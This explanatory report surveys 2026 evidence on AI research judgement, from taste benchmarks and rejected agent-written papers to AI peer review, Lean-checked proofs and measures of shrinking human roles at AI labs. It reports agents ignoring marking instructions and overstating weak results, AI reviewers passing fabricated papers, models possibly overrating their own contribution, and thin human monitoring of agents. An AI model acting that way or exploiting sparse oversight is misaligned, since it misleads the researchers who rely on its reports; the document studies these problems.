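Claude Fable 5 scored highest of the 19 models, at 60%. Kimi K3 scored 59%, Claude Opus 5 51%, GPT-5.6 Sol 48% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 41%.

With only 92 pairs, luck makes a large difference. The standard error for someone who guesses is √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 92), or 5.2 percentage points, so about 95% of guessers would score between 40% and 60%. The best score among 19 independent guessers would average about 60%, which is what Fable 5 scored. The true uncertainty is larger, because the 92 pairs reuse the same 50 proposals. The change in Fable 5's score with effort, from 48% at a low reasoning setting to 60% at the highest, is slightly better evidence of skill.

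Fable 5's score also depended heavily on the kind of pair. In 74 of the pairs, Claude had written the two proposals for different questions, and Fable 5 chose the researchers' favourite in 69% of these. If that figure and the overall 60% come from the same answers, Fable 5 was right on only about four of the other 18 pairs, which is much worse than guessing. Baig and colleagues had asked both the researchers and the models to ignore how well a proposal answered its question, but the models often judged on that basis anyway. When the team hid the question, the models improved by 17 percentage points on those 18 pairs. Some of the gap between models and people therefore arises because the models didn't follow the marking instructions.

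Readers of the study objected that the researchers had discussed their judgements, while the models had no chance to. One of the team replied that it was more principled to let a reasoning model think for longer than to set up a discussion between models. He accepted that a fairer conclusion might be that models did worse than pairs of researchers who had talked. His reply would be more convincing if extra thinking had helped more of the models, but only Fable 5 consistently improved.

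The objection matters because the researchers did much better after talking. On pairs from different questions, with the same filters for confidence and score gap, their agreement rose from 59% before discussion to 79% afterwards. The 59% isn't directly comparable with the models' scores, since the preferences to be matched were also noisier before discussion. But *TASTE* gives little reason to think that a researcher working alone would beat Fable 5, at least in the six or so minutes the researchers had for each proposal.

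### Two papers that their judges rejected

Finished research gives a judge more evidence than a proposal does. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two papers that people had submitted to NeurIPS. The papers were not yet published, so the agents could not look up the answers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model has changed. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for AI use and a separate computing budget, and had to write a paper worthy of a top conference. An author of each original paper then reviewed the result.

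Both authors rejected the agents' work, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They had no complaint about the engineering. The agents had reviewed the literature, fixed broken machines and run hundreds of experiments without human help. The authors also thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and close to their own early ideas. Most of the damage came from decisions the agents made after that:

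- **Weak evidence:** the agents tested ideas on small datasets that were artificial or hand-picked, and then treated the results as conclusive.
- **Settling too early:** the personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration and chose a method after five. The other agent ruled out all six of its approaches within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left.
- **Overclaiming:** having failed to build a detector, the second agent argued that none could exist. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed its paper, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".
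- **Misusing criticism:** an AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper never once recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats, and gave too much weight to a more lenient reviewing tool that had liked early drafts.

The AI reviews raised many of the same objections as the human ones, but they listed fatal problems alongside minor ones, and the agents treated them all as about equally important. The AI reviews were also too generous, mostly giving a "weak reject" to papers that Kirgis and colleagues rejected outright. Since both papers were bad, the researchers could not tell whether the AI reviewer recognised poor work or would have rejected any paper.

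The agents also failed in ways that did not involve judgement, such as exceeding the page limit, writing badly and forgetting instructions. The research team disagreed about whether the agents' inability to find a new approach showed poor judgement or a lack of creativity.

Opus 4.8 did much better in *TasteVal*, where it roughly matched the best expert attempts. There it received a score after each experiment, whereas here it had to decide for itself whether the evidence was good enough and whether the project was worth continuing. This probably explains much of the difference, though these questions also called for more original ideas.

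The sample was only two papers, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. The reviewers had also spent months on their own answers, which makes them unusually well informed but might bias them towards their own approach. The agents had to submit a paper and could not report failure instead, which may have encouraged the negative results. A repeat of the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol went wrong in similar ways, although that agent found real data to test on. The team could not properly test Anthropic's stronger Fable 5, because Anthropic had limited its abilities in AI research.

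### AI as a peer reviewer

AI has done better at criticising other people's papers. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours judging whether 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals were correct, significant and backed by enough evidence. Some of the criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and others from AI.

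| Reviewer | Correct | Correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Best human reviewer of each paper | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| Worst human reviewer of each paper | 79.1% | 36.2% |

GPT-5.2 was wrong more often than the best human reviewer, but more of its criticisms were worth making. It may have helped that the AI reviewers could make at most five criticisms per paper, since a reviewer with that limit will tend to leave out trivial points. The average human review made about nine. When the scientists compared whole reviews, they rated GPT-5.2's as at least equal to the best human review about 49% of the time. That is impressive for a 2025 model, because the best human reviewer was usually the best of three.

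Replacing all the human reviewers with AI would still lose a lot. The three AI reviewers together made only 46% of the criticisms that the human reviewers had made. Kim, Yoon and colleagues also paired criticisms from different reviewers and found that the two criticisms made the same point in 21% of pairs from two AI reviewers, compared with 3% of pairs from two human reviewers. The AI reviewers often lacked knowledge of a subfield's methods or lost track of material spread over several files.

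Another way to test reviewers is to plant errors in papers and count how many they find. People do poorly at this. In one trial, 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 of nine major errors, according to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026). In an experiment at a machine-learning conference, only one of 79 human reviews identified a planted flaw, as Kim, Deng and colleagues note in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026).

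AI systems vary widely in how many errors they find in papers. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system found 71 and the worst 30, while all the systems together found 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information. He did not count false alarms, so a system that flagged everything could have scored well. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), which used 357 errors in astrophysics and machine-learning papers, the share found differed by about 50 percentage points among three frontier models given the same instructions. The best system in *ProReviewer* (2026), built on a small model, caught only 27% of the errors planted in papers' findings, results or conclusions.

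AI reviewers may also find a flaw but fail to act on it. *BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) found that AI reviewers gave passing scores to as many as 82% of fabricated papers, often after raising concerns about their integrity. Those reviewers were OpenAI models from 2025, which newer models have long since overtaken. But a year later, the agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues similarly failed to see how much the sound criticism they received mattered. Weighing a paper's faults against its merits is harder to test than finding planted errors, because experts can disagree about the right judgement.

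### Why checking becomes the bottleneck

Submissions to ICML, another large AI conference, rose from 6,538 in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026. The conference had 17,886 reviewers in 2026, so at three reviews per paper, each would have had to write about four. AI makes papers much easier to produce but does not increase the number of experts who can review them. Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers partly because a thorough review took an expert days, while an agent needed less than a week to do the research.

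A large increase in weak papers also makes each acceptance less informative, even if reviewers are as careful as before. Suppose a journal receives 50 sound papers and 50 unsound ones, and its reviewers accept 80% of the sound papers and 20% of the unsound ones. It publishes 50 papers, of which 40 (80%) are sound. If papers become easier to produce and the journal receives another 400 unsound ones, the same reviewers accept 80 of those as well, and only 40 of the 130 published papers (31%) are sound. To get back to 80%, the reviewers would have to cut the share of unsound papers they accept from 20% to about 2%.

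AI-written papers can be especially hard to check, because they look finished even when the work behind them has gone wrong. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) describes one test in which five of an automated system's 12 experiments failed, and four of the seven papers it produced contained wrong or invented numbers. In another, auditors who had only the manuscript were right 53.7% of the time about whether AI-produced research had hidden flaws, compared with about 50% for guessing. Accuracy rose to 81.5% with records of how the system had done the work. Journals could ask for such records, but reading them takes longer than reading the paper.

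The obvious remedy is to have AI do the checking, and many reviewers already do. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) reports that detection software flagged 21% of 75,800 reviews for the ICLR 2026 conference as entirely AI-written. Such software often makes mistakes, though, by flagging reviews that a human wrote and AI only polished. ICML let some of its reviewers use AI to understand papers and polish their writing, but not to judge the work. In a survey afterwards, 36.5% of those reviewers admitted to at least one forbidden use. Among reviewers who were not allowed to use AI at all, 22.5% said they had used it.

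Adding more AI reviewers helps less than their number suggests, because they tend to make the same mistakes. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a panel of nine AI judges that was worth only about two independent votes. By the standard formula for correlated votes, n judges are worth n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. Nine judges are worth two when ρ is about 0.44, and at that correlation even a thousand would be worth only 2.3. Pooling worked better in Litvak's test because an error counted as caught if any one system found it, but that method also collects every system's false alarms, which someone then has to sort through.

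A human reviewer who makes different mistakes from the AI can therefore be worth including even if they are less accurate. In the same survey of research agents, AI reviewers of 72 student projects reliably caught technical, code and data problems but missed problems of interpretation and context. Human reviewers could concentrate on interpretation and context if they still knew the field well enough to recognise such problems.

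## Why the answer differs between mathematics, laboratory science and AI research

People learn scientific judgement largely by seeing which of their guesses succeed, and AI models can learn it in a similar way. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes the behaviour in its successful attempts more likely. This requires many attempts with trustworthy outcomes, so AI should acquire judgement sooner in fields where results are cheap and quick to obtain and easy to check.

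| | Mathematics | AI research | Laboratory science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a trial | Tens to thousands of dollars of computing | Similar for small experiments, millions for the largest training runs | Materials, equipment and skilled labour every time |
| Delay before a result | Hours or days | Minutes to days, or months for the largest runs | Weeks to years |
| Certainty of the check | Almost complete for a proof that a computer has checked | Fairly high, but results may not hold at larger scale | Lower, because living material varies and measurements go wrong |
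| Unwritten know-how | Mostly the reasons for trying an approach | Unpublished experiments inside companies | A great deal, such as how to handle samples and instruments |

A rough calculation shows how much the length of experiments affects the time needed to collect training data. Wen and colleagues trained their forecasting system on 6,000 published comparisons between research ideas. If developers had to produce 6,000 new ones, and each took two one-hour experiments on a chip that costs $2.50 an hour, a thousand chips could finish the job in 12 hours for $30,000. If each comparison took a laboratory three months, 100 laboratories would need 15 years.

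Unreliable results make the wait longer. If a result points to the better idea with probability r, a model needs roughly 1/(2r − 1)² times as many results as it would if every result were right. At r = 75%, it needs four times as many, so the 15-year wait becomes 60 years.

Laboratory scientists have published millions of results that a model can learn from, but papers leave out most failures and much of the practical knowledge that explains them.

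### Mathematics

Mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. An AI model working in Lean can therefore have its proof checked without waiting for a human referee. Human refereeing takes a lot of labour. One project that accepted proofs in ordinary language needed 30 experts to review 39 submissions.

In September 2026 the research institute Epoch AI introduced a test of unsolved problems that the twentieth-century mathematician Paul Erdős had posed or popularised. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, gave five models one attempt at each of 68 conjectures, with each attempt limited to $300 and 72 hours. A model had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two, and GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none. Astra resolved three more in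 extra attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups. The attempts cost over $220,000 in total, or about $44,000 for each problem solved.

Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, chose the problems from the 652 open ones on a website he runs, taking only those whose solution by a human would merit a paper in a high-level journal. He calls the selection personal and subjective, and it leans towards topics that he and Erdős liked. It is still a much better guide to importance than earlier counts of Erdős problems solved by AI, because many of those problems were obscure and were solved by slightly changing known techniques. One of the conjectures that Astra disproved dates from 1931, and Erdős described it as perhaps his first serious problem.

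Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of its 68 problems had been solved by 29 October. That count includes solutions by anyone, with or without AI, but many came from a single large release by OpenAI. The training data of every model Epoch tested ended before anyone had solved any of the problems, so leaked solutions cannot explain the models' successes in those tests.

OpenAI's 6 October release contained 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results, from an internal model that had tried about 4,000 problems. If each family counts as one success, the model succeeded on roughly one problem in eleven. Most results followed one fixed procedure and used, on average, as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

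Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of OpenAI's main results had a computer-checked version in Lean that October. A company representative said that OpenAI had published about half of the results without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts, because one contained a sign error and the other two depended on that one, and revised 14 more. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, said in Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* that he expected people to find more errors.

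The most important result in the release has held up best. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeta function, whose zeros govern how the prime numbers are distributed. It implies that the function has no zeros with real part greater than 1/2. Mathematicians could previously rule out zeros only in a region that grew thinner higher up the complex plane. OpenAI's model proved that a strip of fixed width contains none, a weaker statement than the full hypothesis, known as the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Number theorists have since worked through the proof, and Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University says that most consequences of the full hypothesis already follow from it, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University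 wrote that a human would have won a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, for the result.

However, it was one of the exceptions to the standard procedure, so it is weaker evidence of what the model does unaided. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, would treat every claim that a single agent solved a problem from one prompt as unverified until outsiders can use the model and repeat the result.

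On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the full Riemann hypothesis, and released 17 million lines of Lean code. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified both the statement and the proof a day later, after running several independent checkers. According to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026), other Anthropic researchers then cut the code to about 76,000 lines with Claude's help, and outside mathematicians checked the shorter version too.

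Alpöge's account, reprinted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, is unusually direct about who made which decisions. He writes that he set himself and Claude to combining two quite different ideas from a simpler setting, and that he guided the work to the right comparable situation. After that, he says, Claude "far outpaced" him, for example by proposing the length of a chain of transformations central to the argument. If the account is accurate, a person still chose the approach, but the AI made many of the later choices about what to try. This is one participant's recollection, and he works for the company that makes Claude.

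### What a proof checker leaves to people

Lean can replace a referee's judgement on whether a proof is valid, but somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians think it means. On 8 September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, with a Lean version attached. In October, a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge showed that the Lean proof did not match the written one. Hansen thinks the Lean code probably solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026).

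A valid proof does not have to be original either. Scientific American reports that after OpenAI announced ten results in August, experts found that two of the most exciting used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly. A valid proof can also teach people little. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a colleague of a mathematics journal editor writes that the editor would have rejected one of the October papers, on one of his favourite problems, because he could not understand it.

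Cheap trials also make it less valuable to predict correctly which statements are true. A mathematician has to decide whether to spend years on a proof or on a counterexample, but a laboratory can have agents look for both for a few hundred dollars. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, a well-known Erdős problem about points in a plane. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard University thinks human progress on it had been slow probably because people believed the conjecture. Two of the five conjectures that Astra resolved in Epoch's test also turned out to be false.

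Choosing the question is different, because Lean gives no feedback on whether a problem was worth solving. People posed the famous problems in these tests, often decades ago, and hundreds of papers had since explored what an answer would imply. Adamczewski and Bloom therefore stress that their test measures solving problems, not finding them. They quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who says that in his own work, figuring out what a crucial lemma (an intermediate result) should state is often much harder than proving it.

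A model that finds a long proof has to invent many intermediate statements as well as prove them. Training on complete proofs therefore gives some feedback on choosing questions, as long as the questions serve a known goal. It gives much less feedback on whether a new field of mathematics would be interesting. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, expects mathematicians to keep deciding which results matter and what research should aim for, even if proofs arrive faster than people can absorb them, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*.

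Mathematics may be the first field where people lose their advantage at deciding what to try next, though they may keep choosing its aims for a long time.

### Laboratory science

Robin and Co-Scientist, both described in *Nature* papers in 2026, show how much of a biology project AI can already direct. People chose the disease for Robin and checked its hypotheses and its interpretation of the data, but Robin chose the molecules and experiments. In Anna Pertl's work with Co-Scientist, people chose the cancer protein and corrected the system's misinterpretation of the task, and Co-Scientist then narrowed its 108 strategies to one.

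A mathematician could have checked 108 proposed proofs overnight, but checking 108 cancer strategies would take a biologist much longer. Suppose one round of a project takes two weeks of reading and planning and six weeks at the bench. If AI made the reading and planning instant, the laboratory would complete about 8.7 rounds a year instead of 6.5. That is a useful gain, but a model would still have fewer than nine rounds of results a year from that laboratory to learn from. Those results would also be provisional, because a molecule that works in cells may fail in patients, and a clinical trial takes years.

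Much of the relevant knowledge is also missing from the literature. Co-Scientist produced no viable hypothesis once Pertl gave it a realistic budget and deadline. An experienced supervisor knows which techniques a new student can learn in a month and which equipment is unreliable. Nobody publishes this, so a model can use it only if somebody writes it down or the model gets data from the failed experiments.

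The division of credit between people and AI can be as hard to check as the science. In September 2026, Anthropic said Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system, Reuters reported. A group in Copenhagen then said it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude, according to The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* Both accounts could be true if Claude contributed a real insight after the group had chosen the system and gathered much of the evidence. In that case, people did the slow part of the judging by deciding that the system deserved four years of work.

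An experiment can confirm that an enzyme works, but it can't show who first thought it might. Users may have given the model the idea, and testing on recent papers doesn't prevent this form of leakage. Mathematicians have had a similar dispute. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University alleged that OpenAI had used their unpublished ideas on Navier–Stokes, which OpenAI denies. A claimed discovery is good evidence of an AI's judgement only if there is a record of what people told the AI.

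### Why AI research supplies most of the measurements

Most tests of AI judgement use AI research, partly because their designers know that field best. Experiments in AI research are also computer programs, so an agent can run them without a laboratory and an evaluator can repeat them cheaply. AI companies have a commercial reason to measure how much of their own work they can automate, and they have records of how their researchers use AI.

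Fields with cheap, quick experiments are easier to build tests for and easier for models to learn, which probably makes the human advantage in judgement look shorter-lived than it is in science as a whole. Within AI research, test designers also favour the quickest problems, such as *TasteVal*'s tasks, most of which a computer can score within ten minutes. Companies may also train their models specifically on AI research, since they want to automate it. A chemist can therefore learn little from a model matching the best expert attempts on such tasks about when it will choose reactions better than chemists do.

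Even within AI research, Claude Opus 4.8 did much better in *TasteVal* than in the study by Kirgis and colleagues, probably in part because only *TasteVal* gave it a score after every experiment. A model that needs such scores to choose experiments well will do worse in most of science, where nobody supplies them.

The largest training runs are closer to laboratory science than to *TasteVal*. They take months, cost too much to repeat, and depend on knowledge that companies don't publish, so models get little feedback from them. Forecasts of the automation of AI research, such as those of the AI Futures Project, are not direct estimates of when the human advantage will end in biology, or even in all of AI research.

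### Whether the skill carries over

A model may not have to learn judgement separately in each field, although the argument so far assumes that it does. OpenAI's *Model disproves discrete geometry conjecture* attributes the unit distance result to a general-purpose reasoning model, not one trained specifically for mathematics. In the BrainBench test, general language models predicted neuroscience results better than neuroscientists did, without ever having run an experiment. Much of good judgement is also the same in every science, such as noticing a missing comparison or distrusting an effect that appears only once.

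Slow feedback makes it harder for people to learn, too. A biologist may complete a few hundred of their own experiments in a career, and many of the results will be ambiguous. The human standard that AI has to reach could therefore be low in the same fields where learning is hardest for AI. In *SciPredict*, experts predicting the results of experiments in their own subfields were right only about 20% of the time.

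The evidence is mixed on whether gains in one field transfer to another. When Tong and colleagues trained a model to predict citations, a little under half of the improvement carried over to biology papers, which were not in its training data. Progress is uneven even between two fields where computers can check the work. According to Epoch AI's *AI in math* (2026), GPT-6 Astra leads on mathematics benchmarks but not on software engineering.

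The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at anything with a definite test, including AI research. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that AI's skill doesn't extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. These views are partly compatible, because Yudkowsky's claim is about work with a definite test, and in laboratory science that test is often slow or missing.

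AI's general skill will probably carry over to the parts of laboratory judgement that don't depend on local knowledge, such as reading a paper critically or choosing between two well-described experiments. If so, AI could surpass typical biologists on those tasks soon after it surpasses AI researchers, and people would keep an advantage mainly in knowing their own materials, equipment and patients. Automated laboratories could reduce that advantage by recording every failed run, but AI would still have to wait for cells to grow and patients to respond.

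## Signs that human roles in research are shrinking

Human roles in research will probably shrink at AI companies before they shrink at other laboratories, because AI companies' experiments are quick and they use AI so heavily. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026 Anthropic's interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour its employees worked. Junior technical positions had also been making up a smaller share of the company's hiring.

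Anthropic clearly hands a lot of work to AI, but people could do a small share of the work and still make all the decisions that matter. To tell whether human judgement is losing its value, we need to know what would have happened without it. Most of the indicators below measure that only approximately.

| What is measured | Latest value | Change that would show erosion | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
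| How often people correct or redirect agents | Over half of successful 4–8 hour tasks at OpenAI (January–July 2026) | Corrections become rarer while people check as carefully as before | People may have stopped checking |
| Whether corrections improve results | Closest measure: Claude Mythos Preview's next step beat the researcher's in 64% of 129 detours (April 2026) | Agents do equally well when people withhold a correction | The 129 cases leave out researchers' good decisions |
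| Share of projects whose question an AI chose | Closest measure: planning is a "minimal" share of agents' output at OpenAI (August 2026) | AI chooses more questions, and they prove as useful as people's | Decisions take few words, and people may simply accept an AI's suggestion |
| Results with and without a human directing | Expert reviewers rejected both papers that agents wrote on their own (July 2026) | Agents alone match agents with a human director on the same problems | People may keep important projects out of the comparison |
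| Anthropic's R&D Automation Index | Claude "leads" 26% of the work (August 2026) | Claude decides what to work on without supervision | Claude models make the ratings |
| Hiring and team size | Smaller share of junior technical hiring at Anthropic (October 2026) | Teams need fewer senior researchers too, and results don't suffer | Managers also respond to budgets and expectations |

### Corrections and the "research intern"

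OpenAI announced a "research intern" in September 2026. It works under human direction but, by the company's measurements, can do some tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI also reported that people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

The two statements are compatible, since an intern works under direction, but the second shows how much direction the system needs. Suppose people intervene in half of six-hour tasks, and the need for help arises at a steady rate. A 24-hour task, or three working days, is four times as long, so the system would finish it without help only (1/2)⁴ of the time, or about 6%. On these assumptions, the system can do three days' work but almost always needs somebody to correct it along the way.

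OpenAI's figure leaves out failed tasks, including any that failed because nobody intervened. It also doesn't separate judgement from other kinds of help, since rejecting an agent's hypothesis and telling it where to find a file both count as interventions. OpenAI's newer estimate, that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks in October, measures success, so it could rise even if people intervened just as often.

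By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, its agents had worked fewer total hours than its people. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this ratio measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. For example, a researcher might have three agents each try a different approach to a problem, then discard two of the approaches.

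At Anthropic, staff corrected, redirected or took over from Claude steadily less often in the year to June 2026, even on the most open-ended tasks. Claude's success rate on those tasks rose from about 26% to 76% in the six months to May. But another Claude model judged the sessions, and it counted a session as successful only if Claude clearly completed the task without needing corrections. If staff checked Claude's work less carefully, they would make fewer corrections, and the success rate could rise without Claude improving.

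### The R&D Automation Index

Anthropic's index uses a scale from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which divides the work of an AI company into more than 60 tasks. The tasks cover six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Each task gets a rating for how much of it AI does:

- **Level 0:** AI adds nothing.
- **Level 1, marginal:** AI is occasionally convenient for looking things up, brainstorming or polishing text.
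- **Level 2, assists:** AI speeds up or improves parts of the task, while a person does most of it and reviews everything.
- **Level 3, collaborates:** AI does large parts under close direction, while a person makes the decisions and puts the parts together.
- **Level 4, leads:** AI completes most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result.
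- **Level 5, autonomous:** AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement.

Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August, according to Raj's *AI is now building AI*. In August, more than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none of the measured areas had reached level 5.

A task that Claude "leads" may still depend on human judgement. If a researcher asks Claude to find out why a model has become worse at arithmetic, and Claude runs the experiments and reports a cause, Claude has led the task. But the researcher noticed the problem, decided it was worth solving and accepted the explanation. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that at level 5, an AI would identify the problem itself, work out what to do, and develop, test and deploy a solution. The rise to 26% is therefore evidence that Claude is taking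 over execution and many choices of what to try next. A level 5 rating for tasks in the "deciding" phase would be stronger evidence that people were losing the choice of questions.

Anthropic based the index on Slack messages and other internal records, and acknowledges that it used its own models to make the ratings. A Claude model might overrate Claude's contribution. The records also leave out what researchers thought about or discussed in person, which would make the human contribution look smaller. If these biases stay the same from month to month, they distort the increase less than the 26% itself. However, if many tasks were just short of level 4 in February, a modest improvement could have moved them all to level 4 and raised the share quickly.

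Epoch AI calls its own ratings "quite subjective" and notes the deeper problem that AI systems may come to do research in ways unlike the human process any such list describes. If agents can share results directly, for example, nobody needs to write a memo summarising them. A fixed list would miss this change because the task would disappear without an AI ever taking it over.

METR found that AI at Anthropic still worked mainly as an assistant, which fits the index fairly well. The Indian Express reports that METR also saw "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon".

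### When faster work makes judgement look more important

Anthropic's staff give much higher estimates of AI's effect than METR does. In informal polls, users of the company's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, while METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered the polls very weak evidence because staff put little effort into their answers and one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. When METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report in May, it had similar doubts about a staff survey, including its sample size and framing.

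The staff could still be partly right. By June, Anthropic's engineers could not review code as fast as Claude produced it, and the company called this an example of Amdahl's law, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Under this law, speeding up one part of a process helps only until the other parts hold it back. If AI made half the work 12 times as fast and didn't affect the other half, the whole would be about 1.85 times as fast (1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5/12)).

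The half that AI didn't speed up would then take 92% of the time, up from 50%. If that half were judgement, researchers' role might seem to be growing, even though their judgement was no better or more valuable than before.

This complicates tracking how researchers divide their time, a measure proposed in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026). The paper also suggests tracking capital's share of research spending, meaning the share that goes on things like computing instead of people. OpenAI's median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at public prices in mid-August, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. If researchers cost $119 an hour, as *TasteVal* assumes for its experts, AI makes up about 39% of the combined cost for the median researcher and 88% for one at the $7,000 level. OpenAI's researchers probably cost more than that, and its AI probably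 costs it less than the public price, so the true shares are likely lower. A rising share would show that AI does more of the work, but people might still be making the important decisions.

### Testing whether human direction helps

A company could directly measure the value of its researchers' corrections to an AI agent. When a researcher is about to correct the agent, software could copy the session and let one copy continue without the correction. If the corrected copies did no better than the uncorrected ones over hundreds of cases, the corrections would be adding nothing.

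Counting corrections can't replace this test, because their total value also depends on how much each one helps. If people correct 30 of every 100 tasks and each correction raises the chance of success by 30 percentage points, they add nine successes on average. If they later correct only 15 tasks but each correction raises the chance by 60 points, they still add nine.

People would also have to let the agents work alone on a fair sample of tasks. METR (2026) had trouble getting a fair sample in February when it compared software developers' work with and without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, so METR's estimate of AI's benefit was probably too low. Researchers asked to let agents work undirected might similarly hold back the projects they thought most needed a person, which would make human direction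 look less valuable than it is.

It is even harder to measure how often an AI chooses the research question. OpenAI sorted its agents' output using Epoch AI's six phases and found that every kind of work had grown between January and August, but high-level planning was still a minimal share. This share understates AI's influence if its suggestions are short, since a decision to drop a project takes one sentence, while the project's code may run to thousands of lines. A better record would include who first proposed each question, what alternatives people considered, and how the project turned out. Such a record would matter more if OpenAI built its planned automated researcher, which, according to Fortune (2026), could set its own research questions.

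### People who stay without judging, and people who leave too soon

People can keep the authority to approve research after they stop checking it. Wilmers and colleagues found that even non-technical employees at Anthropic would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Employees have responded by building tools to monitor the agents' work. These tools may help them find what most needs attention, but they also mean people read less of the work itself. One employee told Anthropic that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

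Human review is even more selective in Anthropic's security monitoring. About 30,000 agents were working on its most-used internal platform at any time in August. The monitoring system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week and passed about 50 of them to people, or one in 2,000, according to Raj. This may be a sensible way to look for dangerous behaviour, but it would not necessarily catch a weak experiment or an overstated conclusion, so somebody still has to look for those separately.

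Someone who approves everything without reading it leaves the same record as someone who reads carefully and finds nothing wrong. Planting mistakes in the agents' work is one way to tell them apart. If reviewers catch 18 out of 20 planted mistakes and rarely correct anything else, the agents are probably doing well. If they catch only two, the low rate of corrections is weak evidence that the work is good. Careful reviewers also miss mistakes. Anthropic estimates that an automated Claude reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website, all of which its engineers had missed.

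Managers can also remove people whose judgement still helps, if they think the savings justify somewhat worse results. Anthropic interviewed 58 of its business customers for a report published on 23 November 2026. About two thirds said they had hired fewer people because of AI, while ten said they had hired more, according to HeadTopics' *AI導入事例の多くはコスト削減ではなく生産性の向上と加速によって価値を生み出しており* (2026). Only two reported that employees had lost their jobs to automation. This is weak evidence about research, because the customers ranged from dentists' offices to hedge funds, but it suggests that hiring may fall well before companies dismiss anyone.

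A fall in hiring would be better evidence that human judgement had lost its value if teams that cut researchers then did as well as similar teams that kept them. The comparison could take years, because it would have to last until bad choices of research direction showed. Keeping researchers is also weak evidence that their judgement still matters if a laboratory needs their signatures only for legal reasons and they never overrule the AI.

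### How people could lose the skill

The human advantage would also shrink if people became worse at judging. If a later group of experts took 50% longer to reach the same scores in *TasteVal*, Claude Opus 5.5's compute multiplier would rise from 2.3 to about 3.5 without any change in the model.

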